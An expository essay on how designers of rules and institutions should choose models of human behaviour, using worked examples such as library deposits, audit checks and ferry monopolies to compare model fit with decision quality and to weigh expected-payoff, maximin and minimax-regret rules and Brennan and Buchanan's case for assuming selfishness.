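# Choosing a model of people's behaviour for design when the most accurate model may not give the best design

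## What a designer needs from a model of people

Every rule, contract, market or machine that serves people rests on an assumption about how they behave. A library that lends without a deposit assumes that borrowers will bring the books back, and a tax authority that audits one return in a hundred assumes something about how many people will cheat at those odds. In economics, operations research and computer science, the designer usually writes the assumption down as a model, estimates the model from records of past behaviour, and picks the design that would work best if the model were true. This often works well, but the model that predicts people best can lead to a worse design than a cruder model would, and two models that predict equally well can lead to opposite designs.

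### The working vocabulary

A *design* is whatever the designer chooses, such as a rule, a contract, an auction, a default option, a patrol plan or a machine's policy. A *model of agents* (economists' word for anyone who makes choices) is a set of assumptions from which the designer can work out how people will respond to each design under consideration. The *payoff* of a design is a number that measures how well things turn out by the designer's own standard, such as a seller's revenue or the welfare of the people concerned, minus whatever trouble the design causes.

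Many designs are *mechanisms*. Leonid Hurwicz, who began the theory of mechanisms in 1960, defined a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance turns every possible collection of messages into an outcome. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007) on Hurwicz and his fellow laureates gives the example of Erika, who owns a piano, and Peter, who might buy it. Each names a price, and if his is higher than hers, they trade at the midpoint. If both named their true values, they would trade exactly when Peter values the piano more, but neither has reason to do so. By asking a little more than her true value, Erika loses only trades that would have gained her almost nothing, and she gets a better price in the rest. Peter has a similar reason to bid low. If the two values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, then in the best equilibrium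 (a pair of strategies in which each does as well as possible given the other's), they trade only when Peter's value exceeds Erika's by at least a quarter. They therefore trade in 28 percent of pairings rather than 50, and achieve about 84 percent of the gains they would get from honest bidding.

A mechanism is *incentive-compatible* when honest reporting is in each participant's own interest, provided that the others are honest too. The midpoint rule fails this test. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, uses *strategy-proof* for the stricter case in which honesty is best whatever the others do. Both terms describe what is in participants' interest. To predict behaviour, a designer must also assume that people recognise their interest and act on it. Li warns that participants in real markets do not always do so.

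The usual measures of fit compare a model's probabilities with what people did. *Likelihood* is the probability that the model gave to the behaviour that occurred. *Cross-entropy*, or log loss, is the average of minus the logarithm of that probability, so lower is better. Minimising it is the same as maximum likelihood estimation, according to lecture notes from the University of Cambridge. *Squared error* is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. In the course notes *Maximum Likelihood (ML) Estimation*, it is the cross-entropy of a model with bell-shaped (Gaussian) errors.

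### What a model recommends and what it is worth

Write *r* for what a person does, u(d, r) for the payoff when the design is *d* and the response is *r*, and m(r | d) for the probability that model *m* gives to that response under that design. The model's recommendation is the design with the highest expected payoff if the model is true:

d(m) = the design d that maximises Σ m(r | d) · u(d, r)

with the sum running over all possible responses. Real people respond with probabilities of their own, p(r | d), and these fix what the model is worth to the designer:

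W(m) = Σ p(r | d(m)) · u(d(m), r)

Now compare a fit score. The log-likelihood of the model, on records of people's behaviour under an old design d₀, is

L(m) = Σ log m(rᵢ | d₀)

with the sum running over the recorded cases. The payoff *u* appears nowhere in it, and neither does any design except the old one. A high L(m) is therefore no measurement of W(m), though in favourable conditions the two go together.

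*Econometrics for Decision Making*, by the econometrician Charles Manski (2019), contains the closest published statement of this distinction. Manski uses the term "as-if optimization" for the common practice of estimating a model and then choosing whatever would be optimal if the estimate were accurate. Nobody can compute W(m) directly, because *p* is unknown. Manski instead proposes listing every state of the world that the planner considers possible, including states that the model rules out, and working out how well the model's decisions would do in each. One way to score a decision in a given state is by its *regret*, the payoff it loses compared with the best decision for that state. On this view, George Box's remark that "all models are wrong, but some are useful" needs qualifying, because a model can be useful for one decision and harmful for another.

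### A deposit on library books

A library lends books worth 100 each, and 95 percent of borrowers return them. Requiring a deposit would prevent all losses but cause each borrower trouble worth 2. The model "everyone returns books" is right 95 percent of the time, but a designer who relied on it would not require a deposit. Over a thousand loans, the library would then lose 5,000 on average, while deposits would have caused borrowers trouble worth only 2,000.

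The full distribution (95 percent return, 5 percent keep) also supports the deposit, because 5 percent of 100 is more than 2, so this example doesn't count against accurate models as such. The librarian only needs to know whether the share of books that borrowers keep is above or below 2 percent, and it is easy to build models that score well but put the share on the wrong side of that line. The table compares four models by their expected scores when the true share is 5 percent.

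| Share of books kept, according to the model | Squared error | Log loss | Recommended design | Real cost per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0500 | infinite | no deposit | 5 |
| 1% | 0.0491 | 0.240 | no deposit | 5 |
| 5% (true) | 0.0475 | 0.199 | deposit | 2 |
| 10% | 0.0500 | 0.215 | deposit | 2 |

The true model has the best score on both measures. Without it, squared error ranks the 1 percent model first, which gives the wrong recommendation. The models with 0 and 10 percent tie exactly on squared error but lead to opposite designs. Log loss does better here because it heavily penalises a model that gives a very low probability to something that then happens. But it can still rank the wrong model first. A model with 1.9 percent scores better than one with 12 percent (0.216 against 0.227, where lower is better), and this again leads to a design with no deposit.

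Two theorems in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) explain why the scores behave this way. For yes-or-no outcomes, squared error amounts to regret averaged evenly over all break-even points from 0 to 1. Log loss also averages regret, but weights each break-even point *c* by 1/(c(1 − c)), so decisions about rare and costly events count for more. Both scores therefore include many decisions that this librarian will never face. The 1 percent model leads to the wrong decision when the break-even point is between 1 and 5 percent, and the 10 percent model does so when it is between 5 and 10 percent. The second range is wider, so the 10 percent model has the worse squared error, even though it leads to the right decision at the library's break-even point of 2 percent.

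The more pessimistic model is not necessarily the safer one. If the books were worth 30, real losses would be 1.50 per loan, less than the deposit costs, and the 10 percent model would lead the designer to the wrong choice. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, however, writing on constitutions, argued for assuming worse behaviour than one expects.

### Where the gap comes from

If a designer knew the probability of every response under every design, and also knew what people value, the most accurate model would also give the best design. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) proves a large-sample version of this. If the family of models contains the truth, fitting by maximum likelihood and then optimising brings regret down to zero as data accumulate. If the family is *misspecified*, meaning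 that it does not contain the truth, regret can level off above zero however much data arrives. The theorem also assumes that the decision does not affect how the uncertain quantity behaves, which suits a shop ordering stock better than a legislature writing rules. Real designers fall short of the ideal in four ways.

Models often use one typical person to represent a varied population. "Everyone returns books" is true of the typical borrower, but the only reason to charge a deposit is the 5 percent who don't. Urban transport planners had a similar problem around 1970. Their standard tool, the gravity model, lumped travellers into flows between zones, proportional to the size of the zones and inversely proportional to travel time. Daniel McFadden, recalling the period in ACCESS Magazine (2002), objected that such a model could not give a relevant answer about a rerouted bus line or a new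 railway. His alternative started from individuals with differing tastes. When the cost of one option changes, some people switch and others do not, and the share who switch depends on how tastes are spread. A model with a single average commuter who prefers the car would predict that nobody takes the train.

The second problem is that a wrong model may be most accurate where accuracy matters little to the design. When no setting of a model's parameters matches reality, maximum likelihood converges on the setting with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, a statistical measure that ignores how much each error matters to the decision. Manski describes a similar problem in medicine, where doctors conventionally adopt a new treatment only if a trial rejects, at a fixed error rate, the hypothesis that it is no better than the old one. That rule limits how often one kind of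 mistake happens but ignores how much harm each mistake does. He and Aleksey Tetenov calculated the worst-case regret of such tests for a wide range of trial sizes and designs. Choosing the treatment with the better average result in the trial always came much closer to the optimum. Some researchers therefore fit the model to maximise the quality of the decisions based on it, which helps when the model is misspecified.

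Designs also change behaviour. Suppose a designer had watched Erika and Peter truthfully tell a friend what the piano was worth to them, and had set up the midpoint rule for that reason. The data would have been excellent, but the rule would have replaced the situation they came from. The deposit may also change behaviour. The example assumes that people borrow as before once they have to leave money at the desk, and records of returns from the years without a deposit cannot confirm this.

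Finally, behaviour does not settle what people value, so the designer needs another source for the figure of 2 for the borrower's trouble. Suppose that readers leave a library that requires deposits for one that doesn't. The deposit may be a real burden to them, of 6 rather than 2, in which case the library should drop it and bear the losses. Or they may have mistaken a refundable deposit for a fee. Their behaviour fits both explanations, a difficulty that behavioural economists call normative ambiguity. In a lecture abstract for the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, Richard Thaler traces much of the problem to economists' habit of using a single model both to characterise optimal behaviour and to predict actual behaviour. That does no harm in tic-tac-toe, which people play about as well as the theory assumes. But he thinks optimisation is a poor description of how people handle saving, careers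 and house purchases, which involve hard and infrequent decisions.

### Two different tests of prediction

Milton Friedman's well-known opposing view, set out in 1953 in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, is that we should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. An expert billiards player doesn't know the mathematics of colliding balls, but he makes his shots as if he did, so a theory that assumes he knows it will still predict them. This answers the objection to simple models that nobody really thinks that way, but it leaves open which predictions should count. Friedman wanted theories that predict the consequences of a change in circumstances. Designers need such theories too, but predicting those consequences is much harder than matching existing data.

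Trygve Haavelmo, one of the founders of econometrics, drew this distinction in 1943, in a passage that Manski quotes. An economist may only be able to observe, as an astronomer does, and hope that a system that fits the past will fit the future. Or he may plan to change part of the system, and then he needs some elements of it to stay as they were. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), used this distinction to attack the large forecasting models of his day. He granted that they forecast well and would get better. But forecasters kept them accurate by adjusting their equations to the latest errors, which helps predict the next quarter but not the effects of a policy that no government has tried. He concluded that the models' short-term record was no evidence that they could evaluate such policies.

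A model can pass the harder test. While engineers were still building BART, the electric railway around San Francisco, McFadden's team surveyed commuters and forecast that it would carry 6.3 percent of journeys to work. The official forecast was about 15 percent, derived loosely from gravity models and, according to McFadden, raised by some boosterism. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2 percent. McFadden later wrote in ACCESS Magazine that his team was partly right for the wrong reasons. It had overestimated how far people would walk to a station, and had forecast a 14.9 percent share for buses when the actual share was 12.2 percent. A designer would have had less success using the same model to decide how many feeder buses or car parks the stations needed.

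More systematic evidence comes from *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022), which compared economic models of how people value simple gambles with flexible machine-learning methods that assume no economic theory. When tested on people from the same subject pool as the training data, the flexible methods predicted slightly better in most pools. The researchers then tested each fitted model on a new pool and divided its error by the lowest error that any of the methods could achieve there. For cumulative prospect theory, a model in which people misjudge small chances and weigh losses more than gains, this ratio ran from 1.02 at the 5th percentile to 2.62 at the 95th. For a random forest, one of the flexible methods, it ran from 1.02 to 6.42. The difference between the methods nearly vanished when all the pools had faced the same gambles, so the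 flexible methods transferred poorly mainly because the gambles changed, more than because the people did. A new design nearly always changes the choices that people face.

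## Compare the designs that rival models recommend

Designers usually have to choose a new rule before they can see how people respond to it, so they cannot wait to learn which model predicts the response best. They can list the models that the evidence leaves plausible, work out the best design under each, and compare the results. If the same design is best under every model, they don't need to decide which model is right. Brock, Durlauf and West (2003), in *Policy Evaluation in Uncertain Economic Environments*, go further. They argue that identifying the true model of the economy, which much of macroeconomics tries to do, has no intrinsic importance for choosing a policy. In their view, a policymaker needs only a set of aims and the probabilities of the outcomes that each policy might have.

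### Designs that work under every model

Consumers lose a good deal by not acting on information available to them. Handel and Schwartzstein (2018), in *Frictions or Mental Gaps*, distinguish two explanations. One is friction, where finding the information or acting on it takes too much time or effort. The other is a mental gap, where people start from wrong beliefs or don't think of the relevant fact. They find that most of the highly cited papers in this field either presume one explanation or lump several together.

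Whether this matters depends on the policy. Suppose that many employees stay in a health plan that is worse for them than another on offer. Their employer could move them to the better plan unless they object. This should work under either model, since people who find switching a nuisance and people who never think about it will both tend to stay where the employer puts them. Or the employer could build a website that makes comparing plans quick. That helps if comparing was the obstacle, but an employee who is wrongly convinced that her plan is the best one has no reason to visit the site. Handel and Schwartzstein call the first kind of measure an allocation policy and the second a mechanism policy, and conclude that only the second requires a precise account of why people choose badly. (The employer must still know which plan is better for whom, which is hard when choices are a poor guide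 to what people value.)

Models rarely agree completely, and more often a design does well under all of them without being the best under each. In *Model Uncertainty and Policy Evaluation*, Brock, Durlauf and West (2004) examined the Taylor rule, a formula central banks can use to set interest rates based on inflation and output. They tested it in several models that differed in how people form expectations and in how output and inflation move. The rule performed well, although there was a reasonable case that rules that also responded to past interest rates would stabilise the economy better.

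Economists often run this kind of check, which they call sensitivity analysis, and they call a result robust if it survives. But Manski points out that a sensitivity analysis doesn't prescribe a decision when the models lead to different ones. The designer then needs a rule for choosing between them.

### A table of payoffs

Suppose a city pays households to insulate their lofts and must decide whether to check none of the claims, a random sample or all of them. The city considers three models of the applicants and gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The payoffs, in millions, are the benefits of the scheme minus the costs of false claims and checking.

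| Design | Mostly honest (0.7) | Mixed (0.2) | Mostly selfish (0.1) | Expected payoff | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 10 | 2 | −30 | 4.4 | −30 | 34 |
| Spot checks | 8 | 6 | −1 | 6.7 | −1 | 5 |
| Full checks | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 6 |

Decision theorists agree on one preliminary step, removing any *dominated* design. A design is dominated if another does at least as well under every model and better under at least one. This step removes nothing here, because each design is the best under some model.

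A city that relied on the likeliest model alone would check nothing. It would probably do well, but its expected payoff would be only 4.4, barely more than full checks would guarantee. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, blames choices of this kind on what he calls the lure of incredible certitude. Researchers earn more credit for a firm prediction than for a range, so they adopt assumptions stronger than they can defend. Many scientists also believe they should settle on one theory, usually the simplest that fits. Friedman advised choosing by simplicity and fruitfulness among hypotheses that fit equally well, though he granted that the choice was partly arbitrary. Manski objects that Friedman never explained why a scientist has to choose one at all. A decision-maker doesn't have to, since the city can pick a design without deciding which model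 of its residents is right.

Relying on one model at a time can also hide the best design. Suppose the city had two advisers, one convinced that people are mostly honest and the other that they are mostly selfish. The first would recommend no checks and the second full checks. Neither would recommend spot checks, because they are not the best design under either model. Yet if the two models keep their relative odds of seven to one, spot checks have an expected payoff of 6.9, against 5 for no checks and 4 for full checks. The comparison therefore has to cover every feasible design, including those that are not the best under any model.

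### Averaging over the models

The expected payoff of a design is the sum of its payoffs under each model, weighted by the probability of that model. For spot checks this is 0.7 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × (−1) = 6.7, the highest of the three designs. The rule uses all the information in the table, and an unlikely disaster counts in proportion to both its probability and its size.

It is difficult to decide what probability to give each model. Brock and colleagues use Bayes' theorem, which makes a model's probability proportional to its *prior* (the probability the designer gave it before seeing the data) times its likelihood on the data. Andrew Levin and John Williams had earlier compared monetary policies by giving three models equal weight. Brock and colleagues criticise this approach because fixed weights ignore how well each model fits, but they concede that economists do not fully understand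 how to choose the priors.

The likelihood sometimes gives a designer little help in choosing between models. Suppose the city has always checked every claim. Even selfish people file honest claims when they are sure their claims will be checked, so all three models predict nearly the same behaviour and fit the records about equally well. The likelihoods then cancel out, and the city is left with its priors, however many years of records it has.

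The choice may not need precise probabilities. If the odds between the first two models stay at seven to two, spot checks have the highest expected payoff whenever the probability of the selfish model is between about 2 and 42 percent. Advisers whose estimates differ within that range would recommend the same design, so they don't need to settle their disagreement. An adviser who puts the probability at 1 percent would be right, given that estimate, to recommend no checks.

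The table also shows how much further research could be worth. If the city could learn the true model before choosing, it would get 10, 6 or 4, which averages 8.6. That is 1.9 more than spot checks offer, so the city should pay at most 1.9 million for any research into the applicants' honesty. A study that established only whether the "mostly honest" model was true would be worth 1.5, because the city would drop the checks if it was true and check everyone if it was not. A study that established only whether the mixed model was true would be worth nothing, because spot checks would remain the best choice either way.

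### Guarding against the worst model

A designer who does not trust any set of probabilities can use *maximin*, which picks the design with the highest worst-case payoff. In the table, this means full checks, which guarantee a payoff of at least 4. The rule suits a designer who could not survive a bad outcome, and it does not require agreement on how likely one is. Many papers on auction and contract design study guarantees of this kind.

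The drawback of maximin is that it takes no account of probabilities, even when the designer knows something about them. Full checks remain the maximin choice whether the probability of the selfish model is one in ten or one in a million. If the city removes that model from its list, the worst payoffs become 2, 6 and 4, and the maximin choice becomes spot checks. The decision therefore depends on whether someone thought the model worth including. Brock and colleagues also object that a model with an arbitrarily low probability can determine the policy if it is the worst case. They think maximin is sensible when the list covers small departures from one trusted model, but likely to give highly unsatisfactory results when the list contains fundamentally different theories.

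Adding models can also push the choice towards fewer checks. Suppose an official suggests a fourth model, in which residents resent being treated as suspects and stop applying if the city checks everyone. In this model, full checks have a payoff of −10, spot checks 0 and no checks 5. The worst payoff of full checks is now −10, so maximin selects spot checks. Caution about selfish residents leads to a different design from caution about offended ones, so the city cannot choose a design just by deciding to be cautious.

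*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) gives an extreme example of how a planner who uses maximin can ignore evidence. The planner knows how well off each person is now, on a scale from 0 to 1. A vote then shows who would prefer a new policy, but not by how much. In the worst case, the supporters gain almost nothing and the opponents lose everything, so the planner keeps the status quo even if 99 percent vote for the change.

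*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that learning the true distribution of the data never lowers the payoff that a maximin planner can guarantee. In the city's table, this knowledge would raise the guaranteed payoff by 6 if people were mostly honest, by 2 if mixed and by nothing if selfish. A planner who also judged the research by its worst case would therefore refuse to pay for it.

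Brock and colleagues offer a compromise that weights the expected payoff by 1 − e and the payoff under the worst model by e, where e measures how much the policymaker dislikes not knowing which model is true. In the table, spot checks score higher until e reaches about 0.35, and full checks do after that. Daniel Ellsberg's work on bets motivates the compromise. People prefer betting on an urn with fifty red and fifty black balls to betting on one with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins the prize. This is evidence of what people prefer, but a policymaker spending other people's money might reasonably want a further argument before acting on that preference.

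### Keeping regret small

*Minimax regret* instead selects the design with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far a design falls short of the best one available under a given model. If applicants are mostly honest, spot checks yield 2 less than no checks. If they are mostly selfish, spot checks yield 5 less than full checks. The largest regret of spot checks is therefore 5, against 6 for full checks and 34 for no checks, so the rule selects spot checks. Like maximin, it needs no probabilities, but unlike maximin it disregards losses that no available design could have prevented, so a model cannot dominate the decision just because every design does badly under it.

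In the voting example, a planner using minimax regret should adopt the new policy when the share of people who prefer it exceeds today's average welfare. If that average is 0.6, a vote of 61 percent is enough.

The standard objection to minimising the largest regret is that the choice between two designs can depend on a third that nobody wants. Suppose that the city could also require a guarantor for every applicant. This would drive away so many honest households that the payoff would be −5 under the first model and 0 under the second, but it would be 7 under the selfish model. None of the rules would select this design. But it raises the best available payoff under the selfish model from 4 to 7, so the largest regret of spot checks rises from 5 to 8. The largest regret of full checks is still 6, so the city switches to full checks. This cannot happen with expected payoff or maximin, because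 they score each design separately. A defender can answer that the extra option shows how much the city would give up by choosing spot checks if people were mostly selfish. But that would be a poor answer for a council if an official who favoured full checks could get them by adding a hopeless option to the agenda.

Manski, who prefers this rule for many public decisions, stresses that under it a planner who can treat different people differently may do better by dividing them between designs. Suppose that the city can run separate schemes in its districts and that payoffs add up across them. With spot checks in two thirds of the city and full checks in the rest, the regret is 3.3 if people are mostly honest (2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 6) and also 3.3 if they are mostly selfish (2/3 × 5). No other split has a smaller maximum regret. Maximin would still put every district under full checks, and maximising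 expected payoff would put every district under spot checks. Dividing the city also produces records of behaviour under both designs, but it means that households in similar circumstances face different rules, which some people will find unfair.

Manski, Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio have applied minimax regret to climate policy, where several climate models are credible and none is clearly the best. Applications to rival models of human behaviour are harder to find. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) recommends all three rules to planners whose citizens make mistakes, but adds that existing applications, most of which use minimax regret, do not study such populations. The case for using minimax regret with models of behaviour is therefore still theoretical, as there is no record yet of planners who used it and did better.

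### When every model on the list may be wrong

All of these rules treat the list of models as complete. Manski acknowledges that decision theory, as he uses it, leaves out possibilities the decision-maker has not thought of. Yet designers usually regard their models as simplifications and don't expect any of them to be exactly true. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for this situation. The designer keeps the list but also considers every other probability distribution over people's responses, penalising each one more the further it is from the nearest model on the list.

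In the notation used earlier, with *Q* for the list of models, the value of a design *d* in the most convenient version of the rule is

V(d) = min over p of [ Σ p(r) · u(d, r) + λ · min over m in Q of R(p‖m) ]

where R(p‖m) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p(r) · log(p(r) / m(r | d)). It is zero when *p* equals the model and increases as they move apart. One can imagine an opponent who picks the distribution that makes the design look worst, but who has to pay for straying from the listed models. The designer then chooses the design with the highest V.

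The weight λ (lambda) sets the price of straying. A high λ makes departures expensive and so expresses trust in the list. As λ goes to infinity, the rule becomes ordinary maximin over the listed models. A low λ expresses a greater fear that all of them are wrong. Nobody has to search through every possible distribution, because the formula simplifies to

V(d) = min over m in Q of [ −λ · log Σ m(r | d) · e^(−u(d, r)/λ) ]

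In the library example, a lost book still costs 100, a deposit costs 2, and the true share of books kept is 5 percent. Suppose the librarian lists two models, in which borrowers keep 0.5 and 1 percent of books. Both are wrong, and both recommend lending without a deposit. For every λ, the minimum comes from the 1 percent model, so the value of lending without a deposit is −λ · log(0.99 + 0.01 · e^(100/λ)). The value of requiring a deposit is −2.

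| λ | Value of no deposit | Share of books kept in the worst distribution | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | −1.0 | 1% | no deposit |
| 100 | −1.7 | 2.7% | no deposit |
| 50 | −3.1 | 6.9% | deposit |
| 20 | −18.1 | 60% | deposit |

If λ is below about 78, the librarian requires a deposit although no listed model supports it, and in this case that is the right decision. But the librarian has to choose λ without knowing the true share. λ is in the same units as the payoffs, and the formula provides no way to judge whether 50 is more reasonable than 100. At a λ of 20, the rule guards against borrowers keeping most of the books, a risk that would justify a deposit many times more troublesome than this one. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warned that a designer who allows for too many kinds of error may find little useful to say about the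 decision.

Another weakness of the penalty is that it is infinite for any distribution that gives a positive probability to something the model rules out. If the librarian's only model were "everyone returns books", lending without a deposit would have a value of 0 for every finite λ, however low, and the rule would give no protection. Before using the rule, a designer should check that no model on the list treats a possible response as impossible.

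Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues derive their rule from conditions on how a careful person would choose. The rule is so pessimistic because of a condition they call caution, under which the designer takes a sure outcome over an uncertain one unless the uncertain one is at least as good under every listed model, after allowing for error in each. For designers who find caution too strict, they offer less pessimistic versions of the rule that drop it and average over the listed models using prior probabilities.

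A designer who thinks that every model is wrong cannot assign a probability of 0.7 to one of them being true. They therefore interpret 0.7 as the designer's degree of belief that this model is the closest on the list to the truth, as measured by the statistical distance. This makes the probabilities coherent, but the closest model can still recommend the wrong design, as the library's 1.9 percent model did.

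## Decide how pessimistic the model should be

Maximin puts caution into the rule for choosing a design, whereas writers on constitutions have more often put it into the model of people, by assuming that those who govern are more selfish than they really are. The library's 10 percent model was also too pessimistic about people, and whether that helped or harmed depended on what the books were worth. A designer therefore needs a reason for choosing a particular degree of pessimism.

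### Hume's maxim

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), reported a maxim of political writers that in designing a government and its checks "every man ought to be supposed a knave" who pursues only his private interest. Otherwise, these writers warned, people's liberty and property would depend on their rulers' goodwill, which is no security at all. Hume accepted the maxim but found it strange that a maxim could be true in politics and "false in fact".

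Hume gave two explanations. First, honour restrains most people in private life, but a man who does wrong for his party can count on its approval, and he soon learns to despise the other side's complaints. Second, a senate decides by majority, so if self-interest moves most of its members, the whole body acts as if none of them cared about the public.

Farrant and Paganelli (2005), in *Are Two Knaves Better Than One?*, restate the point about honour in modern terms. Someone who cheats a trading partner keeps the gain but bears the whole loss of reputation. In a party of *n* members, a cheat bears only about 1/n of the damage to the party's reputation, so the same person has reason to behave worse in politics than in trade. If so, the knave model suits senators partly because it describes them more accurately than it describes shopkeepers, and to that extent using it is not deliberate pessimism.

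Hume's argument from majorities is weaker. He simply asserted that self-interest would always sway the majority, but majority voting magnifies whichever motive is more common. Suppose a senate has 101 members, each independently has a 60 percent chance of voting from self-interest, and the selfish members all want the same thing. They will have a majority about 98 percent of the time. If the chance is 40 percent, they will have one only about 2 percent of the time, and the senate will nearly always act as if it contained no knaves.

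Hume proposed judging a constitution by asking whether its division of power makes the separate interest of each governing body coincide with the public's. His example was the House of Commons, which could have taken over the whole British state by attaching conditions to the money it granted the Crown. He thought it didn't because the Crown had offices to give away, and members who hoped for one didn't want the Crown ruined. Farrant and Paganelli read this as a constitution in which only knavery checks knavery. Hume was a little more generous, writing that the Crown would prevail "when assisted by the honest and disinterested part of the house", so even his favourite example relied on some members not being knaves.

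### Why the average person is a poor guide to average harm

James Buchanan, who founded the economic study of constitutions, and Geoffrey Brennan turned the maxim into an argument about models in papers from 1981 and 1983 and in their book *The Reason of Rules* (1985). They modelled the individual as *homo economicus*, who rationally pursues only his own interest. In a passage from the 1981 paper, quoted in *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2023), they defended this model as the right test of whether institutions turn private interest into public benefit, even if other models describe people more accurately. According to Schnellenbach and Schubert (2020), Buchanan insisted on a narrow *homo economicus* in constitutional economics but was open to different behavioural assumptions in empirical research on politics.

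In the book's fourth chapter, *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, Brennan and Buchanan (1985) claim that if a designer compares institutions using the model that best fits observed behaviour, the results will be "systematically biased in the direction of inadequate constraints". They demonstrate this with monopolies.

Suppose many towns each have one ferry company. A crossing costs 20 to provide, and 80 people a day cross if the fare is 20, as it would be under competition. Each increase of 1 in the fare drives away one passenger. A company that maximises its profit charges 60, and 40 people cross. The other 40 would have paid between 20 and 60 for a crossing that costs 20, so they lose 20 each on average, or 800 in total. The extra money that the remaining passengers pay doesn't count, because the company gains what they lose. At a fare of 40, halfway between 20 and 60,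 only 20 people stay away, and they lose 10 each on average, or 200 in total. Halving the markup over cost cuts the loss to a quarter, because it halves both the number of people who stay away and their average loss.

Let *x* be the extent to which a company restricts its service, from 0 for the competitive level to 1 for the most profitable one. The loss is then

L(x) = k · x²

where *k* is the loss from full restriction, here 800.

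Now suppose, as Brennan and Buchanan do, that half of the monopolists restrict fully and the other half, out of public spirit, don't restrict at all. The single value of *x* that predicts their behaviour with the smallest squared error is the average, 0.5, and a designer who relies on it will estimate the loss at 0.25*k* per town. The true loss is *k* in half of the towns and zero in the rest, an average of 0.5*k*, so the best-fitting single model understates the loss by half. To get the right average loss from one representative monopolist, the designer would have to assume one who is more selfish than average, with an *x* of about 0.71, since 0.71 squared is about 0.5.

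The same reasoning works for any mix of behaviour. The average of x² equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so the right stand-in is

x* = √(mean² + variance)

Here the mean is 0.5 and the variance 0.25, which gives √0.5, or 0.71.

The difference can change a decision. Suppose a rule opening each route to competitors would remove the whole loss, at some cost per town.

| Model of the monopolist | Estimated loss | Rule costing 0.3k | Rule costing 0.7k |
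|---|---|---|---|
| Average (x = 0.5) | 0.25k | reject | reject |
| Stand-in (x = 0.71) | 0.5k | adopt | reject |
| Homo economicus (x = 1) | k | adopt | adopt |
| Both kinds, half each | 0.5k | adopt | reject |

The bottom row gives the right decisions. At a cost of 0.3k, the best-fitting single model would lead a designer to wrongly reject the rule, as Brennan and Buchanan warned. Citizens who choose the rules can show what they call "quasi-risk aversion" without disliking risk. They only have to notice that people who behave worse than average do more harm than people who behave better than average prevent.

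### How far the correction goes

Brennan and Buchanan wanted to defend homo economicus, but the same table shows that using this model can also lead the town to adopt a rule that isn't worth having. When the rule costs 0.7k, that mistake loses the town 0.2k, as much as wrongly rejecting the cheaper rule would. Brennan and Buchanan's wording is more careful than their conclusion. They write that the appropriate model lies "somewhat closer to the worst-case pole" than the average does, and that something "reasonably close" to the textbook monopolist may be justified.

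How much closer depends on how much people differ. If every company restricted its service by exactly half, the variance would be zero and the average model would give the right loss. If companies were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true loss would be about 0.33k and the right stand-in would be 0.58. The example in the chapter has the largest gap possible for its mean because everyone in it is at either 0 or 1.

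A designer who knows only the mean can still put limits on the loss. Since *x* lies between 0 and 1, x² is never larger than *x*, so the true loss can't exceed the mean times *k*. With a mean of 0.5, it must lie between 0.25k and 0.5k. However the companies differ, a rule that would remove the loss is worth having if it costs less than 0.25k and not if it costs more than 0.5k. The designer needs to know more about the companies only if the cost falls between those figures. The homo economicus model puts the loss at *k*, which is right only if every monopolist restricts fully.

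Homo economicus can give the wrong decision over a wide range of costs when few people are selfish. Suppose a share *q* of monopolists restrict fully and the others not at all. The average model then gives the wrong decision for rules costing between q²k and qk, and homo economicus does so for rules costing between qk and k. When *q* is 5 percent, these ranges are 0.0025k to 0.05k and 0.05k to k. This doesn't show which model would make more mistakes in practice, because the rules under discussion might all be very cheap. But a designer who replaces the average model with homo economicus as a precaution may be exchanging a small range of errors for a large one.

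The 0.71 stand-in gives the right decision about opening the routes to competition, but it can give the wrong one about other policies. Suppose the government caps fares at 40 instead. The loss falls from *k* to 0.25*k* in towns with a selfish company and doesn't change in the others, so the average saving is 0.375*k*. A designer using the average monopolist would see no benefit, because that monopolist already charges 40. The 0.71 stand-in gives a saving of 0.25*k*, and homo economicus gives 0.75*k*. If the cap costs 0.3*k*, it is worth imposing, but a designer using the 0.71 stand-in would reject it.

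The designer can solve this problem by averaging an institution's results over the rival theories of behaviour instead of looking for a single representative person. Kornhauser (2002), in *Virtue and Self-Interest in the Design of Constitutional Institutions*, describes a Bayesian designer who does this, and the city could do the same with its three models of applicants. For the ferries, the designer would work out the loss with selfish companies and the loss with public-spirited ones, then average the two losses rather than the companies themselves. The designer then doesn't need a cynical model to represent all the companies, or in this example any extra pessimism, because the average already takes into account the full harm done by the worst companies.

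Brennan and Buchanan could reply that nobody knows the distribution. They say at the end of the chapter that the evidence on motives is hard to untangle, partly because existing institutions shape the behaviour that researchers observe. That is true, and a good reason to distrust a precise estimate. But the right stand-in for the distribution depends on its mean and variance, which the designer is supposed not to know. Uncertainty about the distribution calls for trying several, not just the one in which everybody is selfish.

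### The same people in markets and in politics

Brennan and Buchanan had other arguments that don't rely on the shape of losses. One is that a designer should use the same model of people for every institution under comparison. If economists assume that people are greedy in markets and public-spirited in government, they will find that government does better, but the result will come from the change of assumption. Economists in this tradition call the principle behavioural symmetry and still treat it as essential. Econlib lists it among four ideas without which the field of public choice would no longer exist.

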